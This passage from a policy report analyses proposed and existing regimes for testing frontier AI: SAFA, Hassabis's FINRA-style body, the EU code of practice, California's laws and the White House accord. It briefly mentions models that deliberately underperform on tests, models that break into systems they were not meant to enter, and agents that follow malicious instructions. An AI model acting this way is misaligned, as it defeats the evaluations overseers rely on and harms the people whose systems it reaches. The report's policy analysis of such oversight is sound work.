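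FINRA can demand documents and testimony, fine a firm, suspend or expel it, and bar individuals from working for any member firm. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest, partly for giving them false or misleading information.

Firms put up with this because the law gives them little choice. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association. For ordinary brokers that association is FINRA, so a firm it expels generally can't keep trading for the public.

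The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA in turn:

- FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC. Most need the SEC's approval after public comment, though some routine ones take effect at once.
- The SEC can amend FINRA's rules itself.
- A firm or person that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty, and then to a federal court.
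- The SEC can inspect FINRA, remove its directors for misconduct, and suspend or revoke its registration.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body could put a company out of business before any government official had looked at the case.

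Under an unsupervised copy of FINRA, developers could decline to join or leave after an unwelcome ruling, and outsiders could not appeal to a public agency if the members wrote weak rules. Contracts could give the body some of the power it lacks. For example, each member might deposit $100 million and forfeit it if it released a model against the body's decision. But a contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and those least willing to accept a delay would be least likely to sign.

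Government supervision also causes delays. The SEC can take up to 240 days after publishing a proposed rule to decide on it, more than twice as long as the second version of FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted. An AI body under similar supervision would need to keep its tests outside the rules that require approval.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis published an essay calling for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He thinks artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is probably a few years away (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The body would test frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous.

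Hassabis wanted the body to be overseen by the government and staffed by independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to Scripps News. Industry would probably provide most of the funding. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes his argument that the funding must be enough to attract excellent technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need.

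FINRA is a better precedent for funding and overseeing a standards body than for testing AI models. It mainly supervises how brokers behave and doesn't approve each share before they sell it. A body that tested every frontier model before release would be closer to a drug regulator, so it would need more technical staff than FINRA's example suggests. It would also have to make decisions under commercial pressure, because developers would be waiting to release finished models.

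For the government half of the plan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering an independent agency like FINRA that would report to the SEC, according to a July Bloomberg report cited by Scripps News. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support within the administration. An executive order probably couldn't have reproduced FINRA's powers, since those rest on an act of Congress.

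### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead by themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies planned a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with the other two on a standards body, but most details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. By early December 2026 there was no confirmed launch.

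SAFA would have four main jobs, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. It would support third-party tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted to supplement its tests. If both bodies tested the same model and got different results, someone would have to decide which result counted. The plan doesn't yet settle how they would divide the work.

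It was also unclear whom SAFA would cover. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of openly available models probably wouldn't face its first round of evaluations, although they might later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would set that threshold, so its founders would have a say in which of their competitors had to undergo evaluation.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to 李, the companies hadn't yet contacted everyone they were considering.

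Both would bring rare expertise, but each would need to follow a rule on conflicts of interest. METR would presumably want SAFA to certify it as an auditor, and OpenAI would be one of the companies subject to SAFA's standards. A rule like the heart associations' would let both advise on methods but leave votes on decisions affecting METR or OpenAI to others.

SAFA's biggest gap is enforcement. Stan notes that its powers haven't been defined, so it is unclear what would happen to a member that released a model that had failed a test.

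| Body | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who checks | If a firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members and staff | Members | Nobody | Little or nothing |
| ISEAL-style association | A balanced committee | Mostly members | Independent evaluators | It loses the right to claim compliance |
| FINRA | Its board and staff, under the SEC | Member firms | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with legal force |
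| Hassabis's body | The body's experts, under government oversight | Mostly industry | The body itself | Depends on the powers the government grants |
| SAFA | SAFA, without government oversight | Presumably its members | Certified auditors, and perhaps SAFA | Undecided |

### Would SAFA write a meta-standard?

SAFA would mainly write a single standard. Under the reported plan, it would set uniform safety and security rules for the companies that build the most capable models, whereas a meta-standard would apply to whoever writes such rules. Certifying auditors is closer to a meta-standard because it governs the people who check compliance, but it is accreditation rather than a meta-standard.

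SAFA's work on existing promises is harder to classify. ETV Bharat describes SAFA's main role as setting practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. Suppose each company has promised to protect its most capable model from theft. SAFA could set a single standard by specifying which attackers the protection must withstand. Or it could set a meta-standard by telling each company to define adequate protection for itself, consult outsiders and publish its test results. The word "benchmarks" suggests a single standard.

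A single standard would do more to make evaluations comparable. If SAFA defined a critical level of hacking ability and fixed the tests for it, Astra and Mythos 5.1 could no longer be placed in different tiers because their developers defined that level differently. But a single standard would be harder to agree on. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that the companies were fierce competitors with no consensus on what the standards should be, according to Scripps News. The clothing organisations that merged their codes in 2003 never settled how to check compliance, even though they weren't competing to sell the same product.

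SAFA might do best to begin with incident reports, where developers have less to lose from a common rule. Developers could share a form and a fixed definition of an incident without having to accept a rival's view of how much risk is tolerable.

A meta-standard could also apply to SAFA itself, which would be a scheme owner in ISEAL's terms. A code could require SAFA to consult the public before it adopts a rule, prevent any one group from controlling votes on the rule's content, and publish unfavourable findings about its own performance. The code would address some concerns about who controls SAFA without waiting for Congress, but SAFA's founders would have to accept it voluntarily.

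### The general case for private standards

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the fullest case for leaving much of AI governance to private standards. They don't think private standards are ideal. An ideal system would be democratically accountable, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Procedures that make a rule-maker accountable also slow it down, detailed rules go out of date sooner, and the people who know most about the technology often have different interests from the public.

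They therefore ask which real arrangement comes closest, and compare private standards with government regulation, such as the EU's AI Act and several new US state laws. They draw on the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting an institution because it falls short of a perfect one that nobody can build. They argue that private standards have four advantages: people who work with the technology help write them, their writers can revise them faster than legislators can revise laws, they cross borders more easily, and competition between rival standards helps everyone learn which practices work.

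This last advantage counts against SAFA's design, because if the leading developers all follow one standard, there is less to compare it with. An ISEAL-style association would keep several standards in use and make their differences easier to see.

Mueller and Yoo also defend standards that come from open processes with many kinds of participants. They acknowledge that industry can capture a standards body and that nobody has to follow a voluntary standard, but they expect careful design and government support to keep both problems manageable. Their argument supports SAFA only to the extent that SAFA is open in this way, but three companies drew up the plan in private.

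Mueller and Yoo cite the internet, mobile networks, encryption and cybersecurity as precedents. Matus and Veale's argument about networks suggests that internet and mobile standards are poor guides to rules on testing. Cybersecurity is the more useful precedent because it includes standards for how a company manages its risks, and a company's products will still work if it ignores those standards.

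Private rules can also affect what governments do later. Carleton University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence Through Ethical Standards* presents a 2022 paper by Graeme Auld, Amanda Clarke, Ashley Casovan and Benjamin Faveri that draws on private governance in sustainability to describe three pathways for this influence. In "oppose and fend off", private actors use their own rules to keep the state out. In "engage and push", they work with governments and press for their preferred approach. In "lead and inspire", they try to change how people understand the problem.

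Auld and his co-authors judged that AI ethics standards were then mostly on the "engage and push" pathway, which could favour whichever standard came first because later rules tend to build on earlier ones. They also expected private schemes to keep multiplying, partly because dramatic events can suddenly change what people demand. The Hugging Face break-in is probably such an event.

Hassabis's proposal fits "engage and push", since it asked for government oversight. SAFA is harder to place because a body without oversight could serve to fend off regulation, but SAFA's founders had first asked for a federal role. 李 reports that the White House told them to agree among themselves before it got further involved. If a law does follow, it could easily start from SAFA's definitions, so outsiders have reason to care about SAFA's first rules even while they are voluntary.

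### Cohere, Meta and Sanders

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but, according to CNA, disputes which companies get a say in the rules and who benefits from them.

Even rules written in good faith can favour large companies. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, they would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 25% to the cost of a $20 million one. Agreements among rivals also raise questions under competition law.

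A capability threshold would help, because a small developer would have no obligations until its model could do serious harm. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would also help, because each developer would pay in proportion to its spending. Neither would work if the incumbents controlled the threshold or the fees. Hassabis proposed to address this by giving independent experts and open-source representatives a place in the body, but SAFA hasn't settled its membership rules. Gomez's objection will remain valid until those rules give outsiders real voting power.

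Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes any common body and reportedly advised President Trump against the idea in a phone call last summer. According to ETV Bharat, Meta prefers decentralised oversight, in which each company is responsible for the safety of its own products. This view has some merit, because a company knows its own systems best and separate approaches are less likely to share a blind spot.

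But attackers can switch to whichever developer has the weakest safeguards, so leaving Meta out would weaken SAFA's effect on everyone else's risk.

Meta showed that it will accept some shared commitments when it signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Trump said that under the accord the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If each company writes its own standards, they will differ as safety frameworks do. An ISEAL-style code could require every signatory to publish and justify its standards while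 leaving it responsible for their content, and Meta might find that easier to accept than SAFA's common rules.

Senator Bernie Sanders rejects voluntary rules. In a speech in Washington, he argued that countries need binding international rules because humanity's future is at stake, CNA reports. Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*.

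Mueller and Yoo would reply that critics should compare industry standards with the laws that legislators can actually pass and enforce. This is fair while Congress has no agreed bill, and a voluntary body could begin collecting incident reports within months. The argument is weaker when a developer has the most to gain from breaking a rule, such as when a test would delay an important release, because a voluntary body has the least power then.

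FINRA shows that a country can combine an industry body that writes much of the detail with a law that makes membership compulsory. The danger in starting with a voluntary body is that politicians may treat the problem as solved. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a similar complaint about SAFA, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution. SAFA's founders could reduce this danger by requiring members, in its charter, to accept government supervision and open their records to the supervisor as soon as a law provides for one.

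## Models that rely on governments without a single regulator

Several governments already supervise parts of AI testing, though none has authority over every developer. The EU can fine companies that offer models in Europe, and California can fine large developers that don't publish what its law requires. Other public bodies can only request developers' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have to deal with all of them, often about the same model.

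### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, reduce the risks those models pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't explain how to run an evaluation, so the European Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice. They finished it in July 2025, after hearing from more than a thousand participants.

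Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each developer writes its own safety framework, chooses its own tests and sets its own thresholds, but must follow rules for doing so. It must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This list probably explains why OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for manipulation, after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Each developer's tests must be at least state of the art and scientifically rigorous. Testers must try to bring out as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

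Developers must also have qualified outsiders test the model for these risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The second exception is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but it is open to abuse. A developer that offered poor access or demanded a veto over publication might get no suitable applicants.

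The code's timetable is much faster than ISEAL's. A developer has to reassess its framework at least once a year, and it generally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The full reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

Of the rules already in force, this chapter comes closest to a meta-standard for AI evaluation, because it governs how developers write and revise their own rules. It shares the ISEAL Code's main weakness for comparing models, which is that developers can comply while using different methods. OpenAI could pool five attempts on ExploitBench while Anthropic averages them, and both could probably defend their choice as state of the art.

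*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, but the Act still applies to it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and any company with a turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million.

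The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

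These formal powers are strong, but the AI Office may struggle to use them. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, enough for six teams the size of the one METR has at Anthropic if they did nothing else. The EU also faces pressure from Washington. Soares recounts that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price." Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Four months in, the Commission's publicly known steps against developers have mostly consisted of asking questions.

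### A taskforce to keep the tests up to date

Before the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI existed, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the EU set up a group of independent researchers to write and revise evaluation standards. Such a group would address the gap the code leaves on evaluation methods.

Paskov and colleagues wanted evaluations to have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. A test is portable if different organisations can run it on their own equipment without much extra work. For example, if SecureBio packaged its virology questions with the software to administer and mark them, the AI Office could run them on a new model in the same way as OpenAI. This would have prevented some of the differences between the virology scores of Astra and Mythos 5.1.

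The taskforce would publish updated standards about once a year, or sooner if experts raised an alert. It would keep a list of risks and describe experiments that could show whether each was present. It would also approve outside evaluators, review their fitness every year or so, and audit evaluations by developers, the AI Office and outsiders, before and after a model's release.

Developers would hand over the model's answers on benchmarks, a description of their elicitation methods and the number of hours staff had spent on each test. They would also provide versions of the model without safeguards and let the taskforce train them further. To protect trade secrets, the researchers might work in a secure room at the developer's offices.

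Two bodies created by the AI Act were possible hosts for the taskforce. The Scientific Panel must be independent of AI companies, whereas the Advisory Forum can include industry experts and is linked to international standards through CEN, the European standards committee. The panel would be a safer choice for deciding who may evaluate a model. The forum's members might know more about which tests developers can run, although outsiders could also give the panel technical advice.

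The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The forum met for the second time on 16 November and adopted its rules of procedure. There was no public sign of the taskforce itself in early December 2026.

Paskov and colleagues acknowledged that the taskforce might fail in several ways. It might not be able to match industry salaries, and its procedures might make it too slow. Extra rules could discourage new evaluators when the field needs them. People might also assume from the existence of standards that the risks were under control, especially since it would be hard to tell whether the standards worked. ISEAL's requirement to study whether a scheme achieves its aims would help with this last problem and would have been a useful addition to the taskforce's duties.

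### California's disclosure law

California has taken a lighter approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the main duties for a large developer are to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises the model's abilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments.

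Each developer still decides which tests to run and doesn't need the state government to approve the results before release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about compliance. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, and the damage to its reputation from a court case might hurt it more than the penalty.

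The law does make it riskier to ignore a published promise. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that a Critical rating required certain safeguards and then released a model without them, it would break the law as well as its own policy. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would still have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because Anthropic published its reasons.

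Some of the most useful information never reaches the public. Developers have to report certain serious incidents to the state of California, and large developers also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill text from the law firm Sidley, so an outsider couldn't request them to compare how often two developers' models caused serious incidents.

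The law is also hard to update. An earlier version would have let the attorney general make rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should go further and let agencies set and enforce formal standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favourable and considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both could be right, since disclosure makes sense while nobody knows which tests should be compulsory, but the state will need a quicker way to act once that is clearer.

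In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a guide to implementing laws of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. Companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. A year after the law passed, Ziosi and colleagues thought the checking needed the most work. California has to build its evaluation capacity, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also has to decide how detailed safety frameworks must be, because vague ones will give it little to hold companies to.

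The same small pool of people writes the rules, applies them and works for the companies. Since working on the guide, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on the outline of frontier AI regulation but disagree on definitions and scope, and that such disagreements have often been enough to block legislation.

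### Institutes that can only advise

The UK founded the first government AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one, part of the Commerce Department, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test frontier models and publish methods for others to use, such as Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations.

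Neither institute can stop a release or fine a developer. They rely on agreements with companies for access to anything that isn't public, which is why AISI could run out of time with Astra before it finished its tests. They can publish an unwelcome finding, but the company might then give them less access to its next model.

Government institutes need no permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 the American centre compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions. As with Gray Swan's tracker, one organisation tested all the models. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so a Chinese developer might reasonably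 want another country's institute to repeat the test.

The institutes' network, NAAIMES, makes joint testing possible but has no authority over its members. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, an early example of two governments examining the same model at the same time.

In ISEAL's terms, the network resembles a technical committee without a scheme, because it can recommend that everyone report the number of attempts but can't require a developer to do so. The EU, which is a member, could require it by writing the network's guidance into its code. This may be the network's best route to influence, because its members have already agreed on the text.

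### The White House accord and pre-release review

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on frontier AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Each company has controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment, both during training and after release.
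2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

This is more a plan for checking a company than for testing a model. The first layer mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they weren't meant to enter, but it sets no measure for any of them. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, but the accord doesn't create a common auditor or choose a single testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. The companies could use those meetings to write a meta-standard, although nothing obliges them to invite anyone else.

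The accord creates no legal requirement, but Trump called it morally binding. CNA reported that officials and the companies, at their meeting on 3 December, set other deadlines besides those for auditors and minimum standards. By 31 December, when the auditors are due, each company is also to have an internal team and to announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, when the standards are due, each company will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

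Four weeks is very little time to hire an auditor for work that has no agreed method. Anthropic could presumably name METR as its auditor, since METR already has a team in Anthropic's offices. A company without an existing auditor may have to hire whoever is available and write the standards a month after the auditor arrives.

American security agencies are separately building a classified test of models' cyber abilities under an executive order from June 2026. They ask participating developers for access to any model above a secret threshold, for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The test could show the agencies things that no public benchmark would, since a secret test is much less likely to end up in training data.

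The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessment while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The change would bring the scheme closer to the usual separation between those who write a standard and those who check compliance. But it wouldn't help a reader compare Astra with Mythos 5.1, because the test and the threshold would stay secret.

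### Government-licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious system, which they call regulatory markets. The government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government monitors the results and can revoke a regulator's licence.

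Suppose a government wanted fewer successful cyberattacks by people using AI. One licensed regulator might rely on frequent attempts to break a model's safeguards, and another on monitoring its users. Companies would choose between the two regulators, and the government would renew both licences if both methods worked.

Of all these arrangements, this comes closest to the ISEAL model, because the government writes rules for rule-makers, but it also has enforcement power that ISEAL lacks. Its success depends on how well the government can measure results, which is feasible for ordinary accidents and very difficult for catastrophes that may never happen. Without good measurements, a regulator could win customers by being lenient and still keep its licence. Gujarat's auditors behaved similarly when factories could choose and pay them.

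California has adopted part of the idea. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use, and the agency considers their staff's expertise, their independence and how they handle conflicts of interest. Developers may pay verifiers at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or dropping verifiers, and review its criteria regularly.

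Unlike Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the law doesn't require developers to use a verifier. An earlier draft offered them a strong incentive instead. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is fairer to victims, since certification could be wrong, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

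A companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law to register with the state from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. The 12-month rule would catch some recent job changes that AEF-1's checklist misses.

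The designated verifiers don't exist yet. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that Newsom has ordered the agency to publish its criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline.

In November 2026 a California state report proposed going much further. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names Hadfield among the experts who advised on it. The state would set baseline standards and require developers to undergo independent testing from training through release. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed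 an imminent catastrophic threat.

One recommendation addresses the problem that Gujarat's auditors had. California would consider having officials assign evaluations to verifiers, so that developers couldn't choose their own. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The recommendations aren't binding until the legislature acts. Its members can introduce bills from 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

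### How they compare with the ISEAL Code

| Arrangement | Defined impacts | Indicators | Data | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Names four risks to reduce | Developer chooses, but tests must be state of the art | Full reports to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | Framework reviewed yearly; reports on top models usually every six months |
| SB 53 | Covers catastrophic harm above a stated size | Developer chooses | Public framework and model reports; confidential incident reports | Framework reviewed yearly; only the legislature can change the law |
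| CAISSI, AISI and their network | Better measurement rather than a stated reduction in harm | Their own tests and shared guidance | Access by agreement; some published results | When members agree |
| White House accord | Names areas of risk | None set | Reports to each company's board committee | Regular meetings, with no fixed date for revision |
| Pre-release review | Concerns cyber abilities | One classified test | Goes to security agencies | Internal to the agencies |
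| SB 813 | Leaves them open | Each verifier proposes its own | Yearly report on methods to the agency and legislature | Agency must review its criteria regularly |
| California's November proposals | State would set baseline standards | Verifiers would turn the standards into tests | Unredacted findings to the state | Safety guidance updated after each emergency shutdown |

The arrangements are strongest on revision. Both the EU code and SB 53 make developers revisit their frameworks five times as often as ISEAL requires schemes to recheck their reasoning. SB 53 is also unusually specific about impacts. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But nobody has to explain how publishing a framework would make such an incident less likely, or check later whether it did.

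Indicators are the weakest point. The classified test is the only arrangement in force that would apply the same measure to every participating developer, but the public can't see the results. The EU is best placed to fix this because it already has legal powers, a panel of experts and a seat in the network that wrote the benchmark guide.

### Where the rules conflict

A developer can fall under one law and not another. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to evaluate it for the EU, but California wouldn't count it as a frontier model. Someone comparing that company's safety results with OpenAI's would get only OpenAI's results through California's SB 53.

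The rules on incidents differ more. Suppose thieves copied a model but nobody had yet been harmed. A developer that had signed the EU code would have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days. Under SB 53, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the developer might not have to report it to California. If someone died as a result, the developer would normally have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there was an imminent danger of more deaths. The November proposals would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours and expand incident reporting. Until the definitions match, incident counts in California and Europe will measure different things.

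Secrecy creates a sharper conflict. American security agencies can't share the results of a classified test with the AI Office or a private verifier. If the test led them to ask OpenAI for stricter safeguards, OpenAI might have to explain the change to European officials without mentioning the main reason. California's plan to give regulators unredacted findings would also conflict with the redactions that agreements like METR's allow.

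Even "independent" has several meanings. An evaluator who left Anthropic eight months ago might satisfy AEF-1's checklist, but AB 1405 would bar that person from auditing work they had been responsible for there. The White House accord doesn't define the word in any detail. A developer that wanted one evaluator to qualify under all three would have to apply the strictest rule on each point.

### Could one result satisfy several authorities?

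One ordinary capability test can mostly serve several oversight bodies. Suppose an outside evaluator gives a new model 200 hacking tasks, first with its safeguards off and then with them on. The developer could send the complete log to the AI Office as an outside evaluation and summarise it in the report that California requires. Its auditor under the accord could use the results with safeguards on as evidence of whether the safeguards work. AISI could repeat some of the tasks to check the scores.

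SB 813 already encourages California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has obtained to meet substantially similar requirements elsewhere, as long as they also meet the agency's own requirements. The EU could adopt a similar rule. The network of institutes could help by agreeing on a standard record, because an evaluator who leaves out the number of attempts can't easily reconstruct it a year later for another government.

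Governments with a shared record could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The EU might conclude from the 200 tasks that a model needed stricter safeguards, while California asked only whether the developer had followed its own framework. Governments are entitled to disagree about policy, and they would at least be arguing about the same evidence.

Sharing results could also give every authority the same blind spots. Governments could guard against this by using the money they saved to look for dangers in different ways. The AI Office might concentrate on manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't single out, and the Americans on classified cyber work. Each would have to tell the others when it found something serious, and sharing findings from classified tests would require an agreement that doesn't yet cover everyone in the network.

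## Whether firms comply without a regulator: incentives and the record of other industries

Shared results are useful to governments only if developers run the tests properly, and few authorities outside the EU and California can punish a developer that doesn't. Each developer pays for its own tests, but much of the benefit goes to its rivals, because people who come to trust AI more may buy it from any company.

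### A testing game

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B. Full testing costs a developer 2 units of money. Each developer that tests raises public trust in AI, which is worth 1.5 units to each firm, whether or not that firm tests. If both test, each gains 3 units from trust and pays 2 for testing, for a net gain of 1.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 1.5 |
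| **A skips** | A gets 1.5, B gets −0.5 | Both get 0 |

A does better by skipping whether B tests (1.5 instead of 1) or skips (0 instead of −0.5). B is in the same position, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma: both skip and get 0, although each would get 1 if both tested.

Skipping the tests is worth 0.5 more to a firm than running them, whatever the other firm does, because testing costs 0.5 more than the firm's own share of the trust it creates. Any penalty above 0.5 would therefore make testing the better choice. If shared software cut the cost of testing from 2 to 1.4, both firms would test even without a penalty.

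The penalty has to be larger if skipping tests is hard to detect. If outsiders catch one case in five, it must exceed 2.5. Wrongful accusations also raise the penalty needed. If evaluators catch half of the firms that skip but wrongly accuse a fifth of those that test, skipping raises a firm's chance of punishment by only 30 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed about 1.7. A meta-standard could help even without a penalty of its own, because common rules on procedure and reporting make it easier to distinguish full testing from a token effort.

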